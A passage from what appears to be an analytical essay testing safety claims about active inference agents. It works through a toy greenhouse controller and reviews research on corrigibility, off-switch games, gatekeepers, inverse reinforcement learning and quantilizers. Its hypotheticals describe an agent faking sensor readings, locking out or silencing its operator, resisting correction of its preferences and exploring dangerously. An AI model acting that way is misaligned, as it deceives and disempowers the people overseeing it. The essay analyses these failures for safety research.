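An active inference controller with preferences over readings falls somewhere between these agents. Heating scores 0.021 nats and faking an "in range" reading scores 0.051, where lower is better, so the controller heats rather than fakes while the heater works well. If the chance of being in range drops below about 0.87, faking becomes the better option. The controller would also fake its readings if it could foresee exactly when the greenhouse would be out of range, because an honest reading at those moments would score 2.996 nats and provide no information. The drive for information therefore does least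 to prevent faking when the controller accurately predicts readings it does not prefer.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

An agent that resists the box can still be unsafe. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite an agent's program. In these, the reward seeker behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, since survival lets it keep using the box. The knowledge seeker doesn't act only to survive, but it also protects its program, because an altered agent might stop learning. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable basis for artificial general intelligence. However, they judge an agent by whether it behaves as its designer intended, and a designer could intend something harmful to everyone else.

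The agent in their comparison chooses actions that maximise the entropy of its inputs, so noise can distract it. It resembles Orseau's original design in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, whose goal is to explore its world completely without rewards from a teacher. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) correct the problem with noise by measuring how much each observation changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. They prove that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape.

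Avoiding traps protects the agent's ability to learn, not the people around it. The agent would presumably treat being switched off as a trap too. Avoiding traps would not stop it from running an experiment that killed the plants, provided that it could keep experimenting afterwards.

Curiosity may also be related to control more directly. Kiefer points out that without preferences, expected free energy reduces to information gain, and he connects this with "empowerment", the largest amount of information an agent's actions can convey to its own future observations. Empowerment is high when the agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes, and zero when an operator overrides everything the agent does. An agent that maximised empowerment would thus have a direct reason to remove the operator.

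But information gain doesn't always require control. An agent can learn by watching, as Rhinehart and colleagues' information-seeking agents mostly did. The link with empowerment makes it plausible that a curious agent would seek control in some environments, but not that it would in all of them.

### Exploration with no way back

An agent that explores may also make an irreversible mistake. Many results in reinforcement learning exclude this possibility by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider reward maximisers that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment a computer could simulate.

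To keep that guarantee, an agent must keep trying things, because an option it has neglected might be the best. Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever. They prove that any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it can no longer destroy itself.

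Some of the agents covered by the result explore by information gain. They start with finite uncertainty, so they have only a finite amount to learn and explore less and less often. The result still applies to them, so the declining value of exploration is not enough to make a curious agent safe.

The theorem doesn't apply to the greenhouse controller, which considers a handful of possibilities and has no guarantee of performing well everywhere. It could stop testing long before it broke anything, though it might then never find a better way to heat the greenhouse. But preferences still discourage a dangerous test only if the agent's model predicts the danger, and an agent mostly runs tests because it doesn't know what will happen.

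Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. Eventually it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and agents with the stronger guarantee. This is close to the curiosity that Friston and colleagues hope for, in which uncertainty leads an agent to consult people. However, Mentee is a reward maximiser, so a designer doesn't need active inference to get this behaviour.

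### What the controller would pay

Proponents can reply that an active inference agent never pursues information alone. It measures information and preferences in the same unit, so its preferences limit what it will sacrifice to learn something. Walters and colleagues make the strength of the preferences an explicit setting, and when it is high, the information term has little influence.

In the greenhouse, an "out of range" reading is penalised by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 nats, more than an "in range" one. Suppose testing the fan lets in cold air. The first test gains 0.193 nats of information, so the controller would accept an increase of 0.193/2.94, or about 6.6 percentage points, in the chance of being out of range for one step. With two-hour steps like EcoNet's, that is about 8 extra minutes out of range on average. By the 101st test, it would accept only about 12 seconds. Even over a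 million tests, it would accept less than five hours out of range in total.

Under the full score, the controller would accept a larger loss to run a test, because the score also counts an unpredictable temperature as a source of information. It would let its chance of keeping the greenhouse in range fall from 90% to about 76% for one step to run the first test. That loss is still modest, so the proponents' reply is convincing for one fan.

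It is less convincing for rare disasters. If the designer gives a fire a preferred probability of one in a million, the penalty for a fire is 13.8 nats. The controller would then accept a 1.4% chance of fire to run the first test of the fan, or about 2% under the full score. Few designers would expect that from a preference of one in a million. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the outcome's improbability, so setting a much lower preferred probability has little effect. To limit the accepted chance of fire to one in a million, the designer would need a penalty of about 193,000 nats.

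The limit also applies to each unknown separately. Testing 16 new fans at once would have an expected information gain of 3.09 nats, enough to justify a step that was certain to be out of range. An agent learning about a city or an economy might have millions of unknown parameters. If its preferences don't cover something, they give it no reason to avoid experimenting on it. For example, the controller could set off the fire alarm to see how long the operator takes to arrive.

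These incentives can work for or against the operator. An unpredictable operator is a source of information, which is why the controller gained only a third as much as the reward maximiser from locking out an operator who kept the greenhouse in range 80% of the time. But suppose the operator keeps it in range the ideal 95% of the time and forbids the controller to test the fan. Locking the door would reduce this to 94%, a loss of only 0.001 nats per step. The information from the first test would offset nearly 200 steps of that loss, so the controller now has a reason to lock out an operator it would otherwise have left alone.

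The designer could remove that reason by switching off the novelty terms once the controller had learned how its equipment behaves. The controller would then have no incentive to test a fan it rarely used, and might not detect that the fan had failed until a hot day, when the plants depended on it.

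## Aversion to uncertainty as a source of caution

Expected free energy rewards an agent for gaining information, but its ambiguity term penalises uncertainty. The fifth premise of the safety argument is that an aversion to uncertainty makes an active inference agent cautious and open to correction. Wen attributes both traits to the drive to minimise surprise, which he says also helps an agent cope when conditions change. He ranks plans by risk plus ambiguity, so we can check what each term contributes to these effects.

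### What the ambiguity term penalises

Ambiguity is high when the sensors are poor, whether or not the situation is dangerous. For example, a fire that reliably sets off an alarm is dangerous but has no ambiguity.

Suppose the greenhouse controller can use an electric heater or a gas burner, and each keeps the temperature in range 90% of the time. The electric heater interferes with the sensor, causing wrong readings 5% of the time. The gas burner doesn't affect the sensor but leaks carbon monoxide, which the controller's preferences don't cover. The electric heater scores 0.257 nats and the gas burner 0.021, with most of the difference due to ambiguity. Lower scores are better, so the controller chooses the burner that leaks carbon monoxide.

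The designer could add a preference for clean air, and the risk term would then count against the burner. But the controller's caution would come from that preference. Similarly, the agent that Da Costa and colleagues describe avoids harming people because its preferences are about harm.

The formula gives even less support to Wen's contrast with reward maximisers. A reward maximiser with the same log preferences scores a plan by its expected surprise, and expected free energy is that surprise minus the information gain. Information gain is never negative, so the active inference agent never penalises a plan more heavily than the reward maximiser does. It penalises plans less when their results are hard to predict but easy to observe, which is why the controller preferred a heater that worked 90% of the time to one that always worked. The risk term reduces the penalty for plans with unpredictable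 observations, and the ambiguity term restores only the part of that reduction that comes from sensor noise.

A probabilistic model helps when conditions change, because the agent's observations become more surprising and a designer can use that rise as a signal to stop the agent. But Wen expects the agent to "take actions to resolve unexpected observations", and those actions could range from rereading a thermometer to removing whatever caused the surprise. Expected free energy doesn't reliably steer the agent back to familiar situations either. In Torresan and colleagues' grid, some unfamiliar policies had a low risk because the agents couldn't predict where they led.

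### Listening to people or restricting them

People are a large source of uncertainty for any agent that works with them. According to *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agents counter surprise by predicting accurately "and/or placing themselves in a predictable (and preferred) environment". An agent can therefore reduce this uncertainty by learning what people will do or by limiting what they can do.

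Suppose the operator sends the greenhouse controller one message a day, either "carry on" or "change something", with equal probability. Each message accurately reveals whether the operator is satisfied. The controller can leave the channel open or block it so that it always reads "carry on". The table shows the expected free energy of each option for different preferences.

| Preference for "carry on" | Channel open | Channel blocked | Active inference controller | Reward maximiser |
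|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.693 | Listens | Indifferent |
| 0.70 | 0.087 | 0.357 | Listens | Blocks |
| 0.90 | 0.511 | 0.105 | Blocks | Blocks |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.051 | Blocks | Blocks |

In the second row, the active inference controller has an advantage over a reward maximiser with the same log preferences. It accepts critical messages, despite its preference against them, because they are informative, while the reward maximiser blocks them. The advantage disappears once the preference for "carry on" exceeds 0.8. This is awkward because a designer might well want the controller to have a strong preference for the operator's approval.

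Wen attributes this kind of openness to the drive to minimise surprise, but here it comes from curiosity. An agent that only minimised surprise would block the channel, just as it would disconnect its sensor.

An agent may also listen to people without obeying them. The controller gains the same information from the instruction "change something" whether or not it complies. An agent that understands people may still restrict them, as the controller did when it learned the operator's timetable and locked the door.

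### Uncertainty about the goal

A better-known argument does connect uncertainty with accepting correction, but the uncertainty is about the agent's own goal. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, an agent tries to do what a person wants without being sure what that is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that such an agent has a reason to keep its off switch working, because a person's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be bad by the agent's own standards.

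Suppose the controller wants to replant the greenhouse. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to the operator and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 2. If the operator knows which is true and can stop the plan, the expected value rises to 6. Deferring is still better if the operator makes the wrong decision less than 40% of the time. But if the controller is 90% confident in its plan, it defers only to an operator who is wrong less than 10% of the time. *The Veto Variable* notes that the result weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person is irrational.

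The greenhouse controller has no uncertainty of this kind. It may have uncertainty about the temperature, but it treats 0.95 as its goal, not as an estimate of what the operator wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to serve a person's interests, and that building one is a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that AI systems will normally have settled goals, but acknowledges rival views, including Paul Christiano's suggestion that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility stable.

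An agent can also accept correction without being uncertain about its goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that are neutral between longer and shorter lifetimes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to evading their orders. A designer could give the greenhouse controller a preference for having obeyed each request, but this again relies on the content of the preferences.

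An agent's safety also depends on how it combines its preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* lists five requirements for a corrigible agent: it shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't prevent the press, doesn't cause it, makes any new agents it creates corrigible, and otherwise pursues its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, maximised as a discounted total, can satisfy all five across a broad class of partly observed problems. It recommends separate rewards in a strict order, so that the agent meets the safety requirements before it considers its task. The proof doesn't directly cover expected free energy, which isn't simply a total of rewards. But expected free energy is also a single sum, so enough information or warmth can outweigh a preference for obedience.

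### A brake on self-modification

Caution would matter most in an AI system that could redesign itself. Wen worries that the written principles some companies train into their models may not survive repeated self-improvement. He says active inference offers stronger theoretical guarantees, but he doesn't prove any. Trevor Buteau, an independent researcher, attempts a proof in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026). His website lists the paper as peer-reviewed and accepted for AGI-26, a conference on artificial general intelligence. No published reply seems to have appeared.

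Buteau's agent treats changing its own model like any other action. He adds the model's parameters to the hidden states, so the agent can predict the effects of a change and score the change by expected free energy. The agent has no built-in preference for staying as it is, because its preferences are only about observations.

The model has four parts: perception (how states produce observations), dynamics (how states change), preferences, and initial beliefs. Buteau measures the size of a change by the Fisher–Rao distance, which for two probability distributions p and q is

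d = 2 arccos(Σ √(pq)).

Lowering the greenhouse controller's preferred probability of "in range" from 0.95 to 0.90 is a change of 0.19 in Fisher-Rao distance, and lowering it from 0.95 to 0.60 is a change of 0.92.

A change to perception leaves the agent unsure how its successor would see the world. An exact simulation of the successor would settle this but take too much computation, so the agent makes do with an approximation. Suppose the controller is considering a new sensor model and thinks its error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Its forecast, an error rate of 5%, has an entropy of 0.199 nats. If it knew which rate was correct, the average entropy would be 0.179 nats. The difference, about 0.019 nats, is the cost of not knowing its successor. If the possible rates were 3% and 7%, the cost would be only 0.004 nats. Halving the spread thus cuts the cost to less than a quarter.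 Buteau argues that the spread grows with the size of the change, which gives the bound

added ambiguity ≥ constant × d².

Changes to the other three parts add no ambiguity, but they alter what the successor does. The agent judges the successor's behaviour by its present preferences. If its own behaviour is already close to ideal, a departure from it raises risk, and Buteau again derives a lower bound proportional to d². An agent that keeps changing in the same direction moves further from its starting point with each step, so if the steps are equal, the bound on the total added risk grows roughly as the cube of the number of steps.

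The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The agent scores changes to itself, and its methods of predicting them, with the same expected free energy it uses for everything else.
- It can't afford to simulate its successor exactly.
- A change to the model alters the agent's policy at least in proportion to its size, except near isolated thresholds.
- The agent's observations can reveal the changes, and it visits the states where they make a difference.

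The third assumption fails for a greenhouse controller that always takes the best policy. It would run the heater with any preference for "in range" above about 0.76. Lowering the preference from 0.95 to 0.77 therefore leaves it no worse off, while lowering it to 0.75 makes it idle and leaves it 0.535 nats per step worse off. Buteau's simulated agents used a softmax, so their behaviour changed more gradually. The second assumption is also weaker than it looks, because an AI agent could run a copy of its successor on a spare computer and watch what the copy did. This could remove much of the uncertainty without requiring an exact simulation.

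Buteau's way of counting that uncertainty has a further problem. His hidden states include the agent's model, so the ordinary definition of ambiguity would measure only the uncertainty left once the agent knew both the world and the model. In the sensor example this is 0.179 nats, which excludes the extra 0.019. His proof conditions on the world alone, so it counts the 0.019 nats as a penalty. Versions of active inference with novelty terms treat the same quantity as a benefit, as they did with the first test of the extractor fan. A defender could reply that the successor, not the agent making the decision, would do the learning, but the theory would then need a rule for whose information counts.

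The squared distance also penalises small steps very little. Moving the controller's preference from 0.95 to 0.60 in one step gives a squared distance of 0.84. In 100 equal steps, the squared distances add up to only 0.0084. Buteau's result about repeated changes assumes that the original agent foresees and judges the whole sequence. But after each change, the successor decides on the next one using its own model and preferences.

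### What the simulations measured

Buteau tested the theory on small, randomly generated models with 3 to 12 hidden states and 28 to 1,738 parameters. He changed their perception along four kinds of path, from straight lines to random walks, and measured how far it diverged from the original. On all four, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the distance, with exponents between 2.01 and 2.08.

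This agreement provides little evidence about active inference, because the divergence between any two similar distributions is about half the squared Fisher–Rao distance, whatever kind of agent uses them. For probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, for example, the divergence is 0.017 nats and half the squared distance is 0.019.

The tests of risk were more informative. In agents with accurate models, a large change to preferences added an average of 0.0068 nats to the risk. Changes to dynamics and initial beliefs added less than the experiment could reliably detect, and changes to perception slightly reduced the risk. Even the increase from changing preferences was small, less than a twentieth of the value of testing the fan once, although that value comes from a different model.

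Buteau also modified some models step by step, each time choosing the change that most increased the agent's empowerment, meaning its influence over its future observations. The changes went mostly into the dynamics, added almost no ambiguity, and raised the forecast risk to only about 0.0001 nats. He regards changes to dynamics as relatively safe because they neither blind the agent nor move it far from its preferences. But a change of this kind, better forecasts of gusts, turned the greenhouse controller from a matcher into a maximiser. The check that ambiguity and risk provide is therefore weakest for a kind of change that can undo an agent's restraint.

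None of the simulated agents decided whether to modify itself. Buteau proposes a future experiment in which an agent would choose among successors at different distances. If the agent didn't avoid the distant ones, the calculated penalty would not be a deterrent.

### The same brake on correction

Buteau assumes that the agent starts with good preferences, and he concedes that the brake resists every change, including improvements. Suppose the designer meant to give the greenhouse controller a preference of 0.95 but typed 0.60. The controller idles, which matches its preferences exactly and has a risk of zero. After the correction it would run the heater, which has a risk of 0.226 nats per step under its present preferences. By those preferences, the correction is a loss of 22.6 nats over 100 steps.

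In Buteau's view, correction must then come from outside the agent's own objective, and his theorem doesn't cover changes that other people make. But a controller that can foresee the operator's correction can score the policy of allowing it, and under the controller's current preferences, blocking the correction scores better.

This resistance could also preserve factual mistakes. When Buteau gave agents inaccurate models, they rated some changes poorly even though those changes would have reduced their actual risk. Wen similarly predicts, under the heading of self-preservation, that his own agents will make "conservative updates". His example is an agent that finds errors in its model of colour but recommends changing it gradually to protect its skill with shapes. Gradual change may be sensible engineering, but it could delay a correction that people want immediately.

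Buteau's brake relaxes for a "desperate" agent, one that predicts from its model that it will fail to reach its preferences. Such an agent may find that a radical change reduces its risk. In his simulations, radical changes offered desperate agents a reduction of 0.21 to 0.38 nats, compared with 0.002 to 0.011 for the others. He describes this as a 100- to 400-fold relaxation, but his figures for models of the same size give a factor of roughly 30 to 130.

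Buteau considers the relaxation desirable in an aligned agent because its crisis would also be a crisis for the people it serves. But people can make an agent desperate by restraining it. If the operator cuts off the heater's power because the controller is misbehaving, the controller will forecast failure, and its resistance to radical self-modification will weaken just when the operator is trying to contain it. He thinks people could detect desperation early from rising expected free energy, a shrinking planning horizon and reduced information-seeking. This would help only if the agent reported those quantities accurately.

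### Free energy as a measure for a gatekeeper

A designer can also use free energy to check an agent without having the agent minimise it. Walters and colleagues tested this kind of gatekeeper in simulated motorway traffic. Each run had 24 vehicles. Twelve were background traffic that changed lanes aggressively, and the other 12 could drive in either a "Hotshot" style, which tolerated tailgating and risky lane changes, or a "Defensive" one.

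Vehicles with a gatekeeper started as Hotshots. Every five steps, the gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and calculated the vehicle's risk from a loss that combined speed, collisions and distance from other cars. It averaged this risk with the risks that nearby gatekeepers had calculated. If the average rose above 2.2, the gatekeeper switched the vehicle to Defensive driving, and switched it back once the average fell below 1.8.

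Walters and colleagues compared four conditions, simulating each 1,200 times for up to 80 steps: all 12 vehicles driving as Hotshots, all 12 driving defensively, gatekeepers on four of them, and gatekeepers on all 12. With gatekeepers on all 12, the vehicles crashed about as rarely as Defensive drivers for the first half of the run, while travelling at close to Hotshot speeds. Around step 25, their loss was substantially lower than in either condition without gatekeepers. Later they crashed more often than the Defensive drivers. With only four gatekeepers, the vehicles crashed slightly but measurably less often than Hotshots. Typically, between 10% and 40% of the vehicles drove defensively at any time.

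The study shows that looking ahead can improve the choice between two driving styles, but it doesn't show that free energy is a good measure of danger. The gatekeepers could observe everything in their simulated futures, so Walters and colleagues dropped the terms for uncertainty and information. This left the expected loss, with later losses counting for less, which is a standard measure in reinforcement learning. They also didn't compare their gatekeeper with a simpler one, such as a rule that switched to Defensive driving whenever another car came too close.

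A gatekeeper could still be a safer use of the theory than an agent that minimises free energy. The gatekeeper in the simulation could only switch between two driving styles, so it could not seize control of anything else.

But a gatekeeper would overlook anything missing from its hidden preferences. A greenhouse gatekeeper that cared only about keeping a 95% chance of the right temperature would approve a plan to lock out an operator who lowered that chance to 80%. If it used the full expected free energy, it would also give plans credit for the information they were expected to provide, and a plan to test 16 new fans at once could earn enough credit to offset a guaranteed cold spell.

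LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a similar way to separate judgement from action, without relying on free energy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the research team at LawZero, a nonprofit. The proposed system predicts events without pursuing goals, and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A separate guardrail withholds any answer whose estimated risk is too high. The paper gives a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to make such a predictor dangerous.

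A gatekeeper also has to forecast what the agent will do. This was easy on the simulated motorway, where each vehicle followed fixed rules and none tried to deceive its gatekeeper. A capable agent might work out the hidden preferences from the plans its gatekeeper rejected, then look for a harmful plan the gatekeeper would accept.

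## Preferences learned from human behaviour

A preference for an unlocked door protects the operator only if the designer thinks of including it. The sixth premise of the safety argument is that people can write down acceptable preferences, or that the agent can learn them from people. Jeff Beck distrusts goals written by hand. In *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models*, an interview released in December 2025, he considers a self-driving car that has to hit either a squirrel or a cat. Most people would want it to spare the cat, so a designer might deduct 10 points for a squirrel and 50 for a cat. Beck calls such numbers more or less made up. Preferences written by hand have the same problem. If these penalties were log preferences, hitting the cat would be e^40 times less probable than hitting the squirrel under the agent's preference distribution, and nobody could justify choosing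 e^40 rather than e^4.

### Learning from the agent's own experience

An agent could instead learn its preferences. Da Costa and colleagues note that preferences in active inference can depend on data, so they can change over time. Noor Sajid and colleagues, including Friston, tested this in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), using FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes in it, and a small three-dimensional environment. Their agents received no reward and learned from their own experience which states or observations to prefer. The agents formed confident preferences and acted to satisfy them when the world stayed the same, but their preferences remained uncertain and they went on exploring when it kept changing.

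Learning preferences from experience helps a designer who can't specify a reward, but what an agent often experiences may not be what anybody wants. The greenhouse controller that took its preferences from past readings had this problem after somebody unplugged the heater. If such a controller keeps all its readings, the mistake also gets harder to correct the longer it runs. Suppose only 10 of its first 100 readings were in range. It would need 80 in-range readings in a row before its preferences gave "in range" a probability of one half. After 10,000 readings with the same proportion in range, it would need 8,000.

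### Beck's proposal

Beck would learn the preferences from people. He described the method in comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

The designer first records how often each action and each outcome occurs when people make decisions in some domain. The decisions have to be acceptable but needn't be the best possible. The designer then trains an agent to reproduce these frequencies. If that works, the agent behaves like the average person in the record. Finally, the designer chooses some outcomes and trains a second agent to produce them more often while taking each action as often as before.

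To train the agents, Beck would minimise the free energy of the expected future. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) defines this, for a policy π, as

F(π) = D(q(o, s, θ|π) ‖ p(o, s, θ)).

The first distribution is the agent's forecast of observations o, hidden states s and model parameters θ over the whole plan. The second is the agent's model biased towards what it prefers. Designers usually define preferences over outcomes alone, but Beck would include actions too. For a greenhouse controller with a perfect sensor and a known model, the score becomes the divergence of the controller's forecast actions and outcomes from those in the record.

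Suppose an experienced grower used to run the greenhouse by hand. The weather was cold half the time and mild the other half. The right choice was to heat when it was cold and idle when it was mild. This kept the greenhouse in range 95% of the time, while the wrong choice did so 35% of the time. The grower chose correctly three times out of four, so the grower heated in half of all recorded steps and the greenhouse was in range in 80% of them.

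The first agent would reproduce these figures, including the 20% of steps out of range. The designer then asks a second agent for 85% in range, with the heater still running in half the steps. It can do this by choosing correctly five times out of six. Perfect timing would raise the figure to 95% without changing how often the heater runs. But no timing could reach 99%, because even the right choice sometimes fails. Beck acknowledges that some outcome distributions are out of reach, and suggests finding the limits by shifting the outcomes slightly, retraining the agent and repeating.

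### Why the actions have to stay fixed

A controller can use drastic means to produce a small change in outcomes. Suppose locking out the operator would also raise the figure from 80% to 85%, with no improvement in the controller's timing. If the preferences cover only outcomes, better timing and locking out the operator both match them exactly, so both have zero risk and the controller has no reason to prefer either.

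The record of actions breaks the tie. If the grower locked the door in one step out of a thousand, perhaps while replacing a pane, a controller that always kept it locked would incur 6.9 nats per step, the same as under a preference of 0.999 for an open door. Unlike that preference, the record also penalises jamming the vents and setting off false fire alarms, because the grower seldom or never did those things. The main attraction of Beck's proposal is that nobody has to anticipate such actions for them to be penalised.

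The protection depends on what counts as an action. In his comments, Beck asks whether his brain ends at the base of his skull, at his fingertips or at the items on his desk. Da Costa and colleagues draw the boundary around the brain, so even an agent's own arm belongs to the outside world. The narrowest choice for a computer agent would be to count only its keystrokes as actions, but an agent can write a virus using ordinary keystrokes in ordinary proportions. A record of finished programs would show that people seldom write viruses, but somebody would first have to identify which programs were viruses.

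Average frequencies also don't specify when each action occurs. With two-hour steps, one locked step in a thousand is about one every 83 days. The controller could match this frequency exactly by locking the door only when the operator came to switch it off. To prevent this, the record would have to include the situation in which each action occurred, which needs far more data. The second agent also needs some freedom to depart from the grower's timing, because it improves the outcomes through better timing.

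### The proposal in 2026

Beck returned to the idea in January 2026 in *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?*, an episode of Machine Learning Street Talk. He would now derive the goals by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, according to the show's transcript (*Dr. Jeff Beck*, 2026). This method infers a reward function that would explain people's observed behaviour, while assuming as little else about that behaviour as possible. Beck says he likes to call it active inference because the two are so similar.

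Beck gives the example of an AI system told to end world hunger, which might do so by killing everybody. He would instead estimate the present distribution of human actions and outcomes, including how many people go hungry, and turn this into a reward function. He would then shift the outcomes "a little bit" and evaluate the consequences before going further.

The review after each change is a useful addition, but this version puts fewer limits on the system's methods. Beck expects the first system to mimic human behaviour "or at least" to achieve the same outcomes, and only mimicry restricts how it acts. He doesn't repeat the condition that the actions should stay fixed when the outcomes change. Without it, a system could reduce hunger by 1% by killing 1% of the hungry. The designer could add deaths to the list of outcomes, but would again have to anticipate every harmful method.

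Beck is fairly relaxed about AI systems going rogue and worries more about what malicious people will do with them. He thinks designers will probably be all right as long as they specify the objective and understand it. But understanding an objective includes knowing what a capable system would do to achieve it, which is the hard part of his hunger example.

### Beliefs and values in one record

In the December interview, Beck himself describes a difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning. He says that people's actions depend on both their beliefs and their values, and that it is mathematically impossible to separate the two from actions alone.

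Suppose a grower leaves the heater off one night, when heating would cost 20. Perhaps the grower thinks the chance of frost is 10% and the plants are worth 100, so the expected loss is 10. Or perhaps the grower thinks the chance is 60% but the plants are worth only 15, so the expected loss is 9. Either way, leaving the heater off is sensible, and the record looks the same. If the controller then gets a better forecast that makes frost certain, it will turn on the heater if it has inferred the first set of beliefs and values, but let the plants die if it has inferred the second.

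Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning gets round this by assuming that people draw the best possible inferences from what they observe. In his comments on Byrnes's post, Beck called that assumption incredible and described the brain as "massively suboptimal". The method he recommended in 2026 would therefore treat people's factual mistakes as values. If growers underestimate frost, the controller will infer that they don't care much about their plants. Da Costa and colleagues' proposal has the same difficulty if an agent has to infer a person's model from behaviour alone, because that model contains both what the person expects and what they want.

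Beck's original proposal partly avoids the problem, because an agent that only reproduces the record doesn't need to know why people acted as they did. Their reasons matter when the designer wants different outcomes or the agent knows something the people didn't, which is true in most cases where the agent would do better than they did.

According to Beck, two people who disagree about a decision get round this problem by asking each other for their reasons and comparing the relevant facts. If they still disagree once each has a good model of how the other forms beliefs, the disagreement must be about values. A controller could likewise ask the grower how likely frost seemed that night. The answers would usefully supplement the record of behaviour, but people sometimes misreport their reasons, and the agent would have to ask honestly and use the answers well.

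### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes likes the aim of an AI system that follows human norms and can still do research as well as a person, but he doubts that Beck's record could produce one. He says most human actions are invisible, such as recalling a memory or deciding what to think about next. Visible actions are hard to identify too, since a deliberate movement may look the same on camera as one caused by a jostle or a gust of wind. Innovation also creates situations the data doesn't cover, since no record shows what people do with a gadget that an AI system has just invented.

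Before expanding on these objections, Byrnes asked whether an active inference agent and a reinforcement learning agent could be the same program described in two ways. Beck answered mostly by translating between the two frameworks, and said that the average distribution of an agent's actions and observations is enough to define the agent.

This partly answers the point about thoughts, because nobody has to record what people were thinking if averages of visible behaviour are enough to define the agent. But an average omits the steps a person took to reach a decision, and an agent that has to do research needs some way of reaching new decisions. Byrnes replied with a fuller list of objections and added that understanding the world better than humans do would probably require trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. A November 2025 copy of *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies* contains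 no answer to that list.

The objection about invisible thoughts is now weaker for written work, because language models begin by imitating text, and people write down many of the intermediate steps in a proof or a program. The objection about inventions remains strong, and some of Beck's later remarks support it. In the December interview, he complains that engineers train robots to put away groceries by copying people, so the robots don't learn the physics of their surroundings. He says engineers need to stop relying on demonstrations and give robots accurate models of the world so that they can cope with new tasks.

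Beck also discusses how an agent should behave when something new appears. In one example, a warehouse robot that has never seen a cat registers a sharp rise in surprise and stops. It sends a picture to a server, receives several possible models of the animal, and watches to see which one fits. In January, however, he said that a robot that simply stopped at every new object would be no good. It should prod an unfamiliar beach ball as a child would, though the most informative experiment might be to kick the ball as hard as it can. He would test such a robot in simulation first, and he wants safety constraints on AI systems that run laboratories. A record of human behaviour would help if it showed how people treat unfamiliar objects, but the designer would have to decide which familiar objects the new one resembled.

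### Quantilizers

Beck's second agent has to take each action as often as people do. Other methods, such as the one Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), also start from human behaviour but allow limited departures from it. A quantilizer takes a base distribution over plans, such as the plans a person might make, and ranks the plans by expected utility. It then draws a plan at random, in proportion to the base probabilities, from the best fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1).

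The top tenth has a total base probability of 0.1, so drawing only from it makes each of its plans ten times as likely, and the other plans are never chosen. In general, drawing from the top fraction q makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm from the quantilizer's choice is at most 1/q times the expected harm from a plan drawn from the base distribution. This holds for any kind of harm, including harms the designer never thought of. Taylor also proves that no method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

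The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If people have a one in a million chance of making a disastrous plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chance of at most one in 10,000. A designer might accept that for a greenhouse but not for a nuclear power station. The bound also weakens quickly if the agent makes many separate choices. With q = 0.1, 100 choices could make some sequences of actions 10^100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the agent has to choose a whole plan at once.

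### Penalties for leaving a base model

Developers of language models have often used a softer limit. They first train a base model to imitate text, then use reinforcement learning to raise a reward r that stands for human approval. To stop the model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for its divergence from the base model. If π is the new model's distribution over outputs and π₀ is the base model's, training maximises

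E[r] − β D(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, the last of whom also works on active inference, explain the consequence in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Define a target distribution

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

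E[r] − β D(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z − β D(π ‖ π\*).

Since β ln Z is a constant, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π\*. The target has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

Training of this kind therefore already matches a distribution, and its objective has the same form as the risk term in expected free energy. The main difference is that the target distribution covers the model's outputs, which are its actions, whereas prior preferences usually cover what the agent observes. In this respect, a penalised language model is closer to Beck's proposal than the usual active inference agent is, although the model's developers describe it as a reward maximiser.

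The lock example shows how the limits compare. Suppose the controller chooses one plan for 100 steps, and the grower would choose a plan with a locked door once in a thousand. The reward is the number of steps the greenhouse stays in range, which is 94 for a plan with a locked door and 80 for any other plan.

| Method | Chance of a locked door |
|---|---|
| Copy the grower's actions (Beck) | 0.1% |
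| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% |
| Penalty, β = 5 | 1.6% |
| Penalty, β = 2 | 52% |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 99.9% |
| Plain reward maximiser | 100% |

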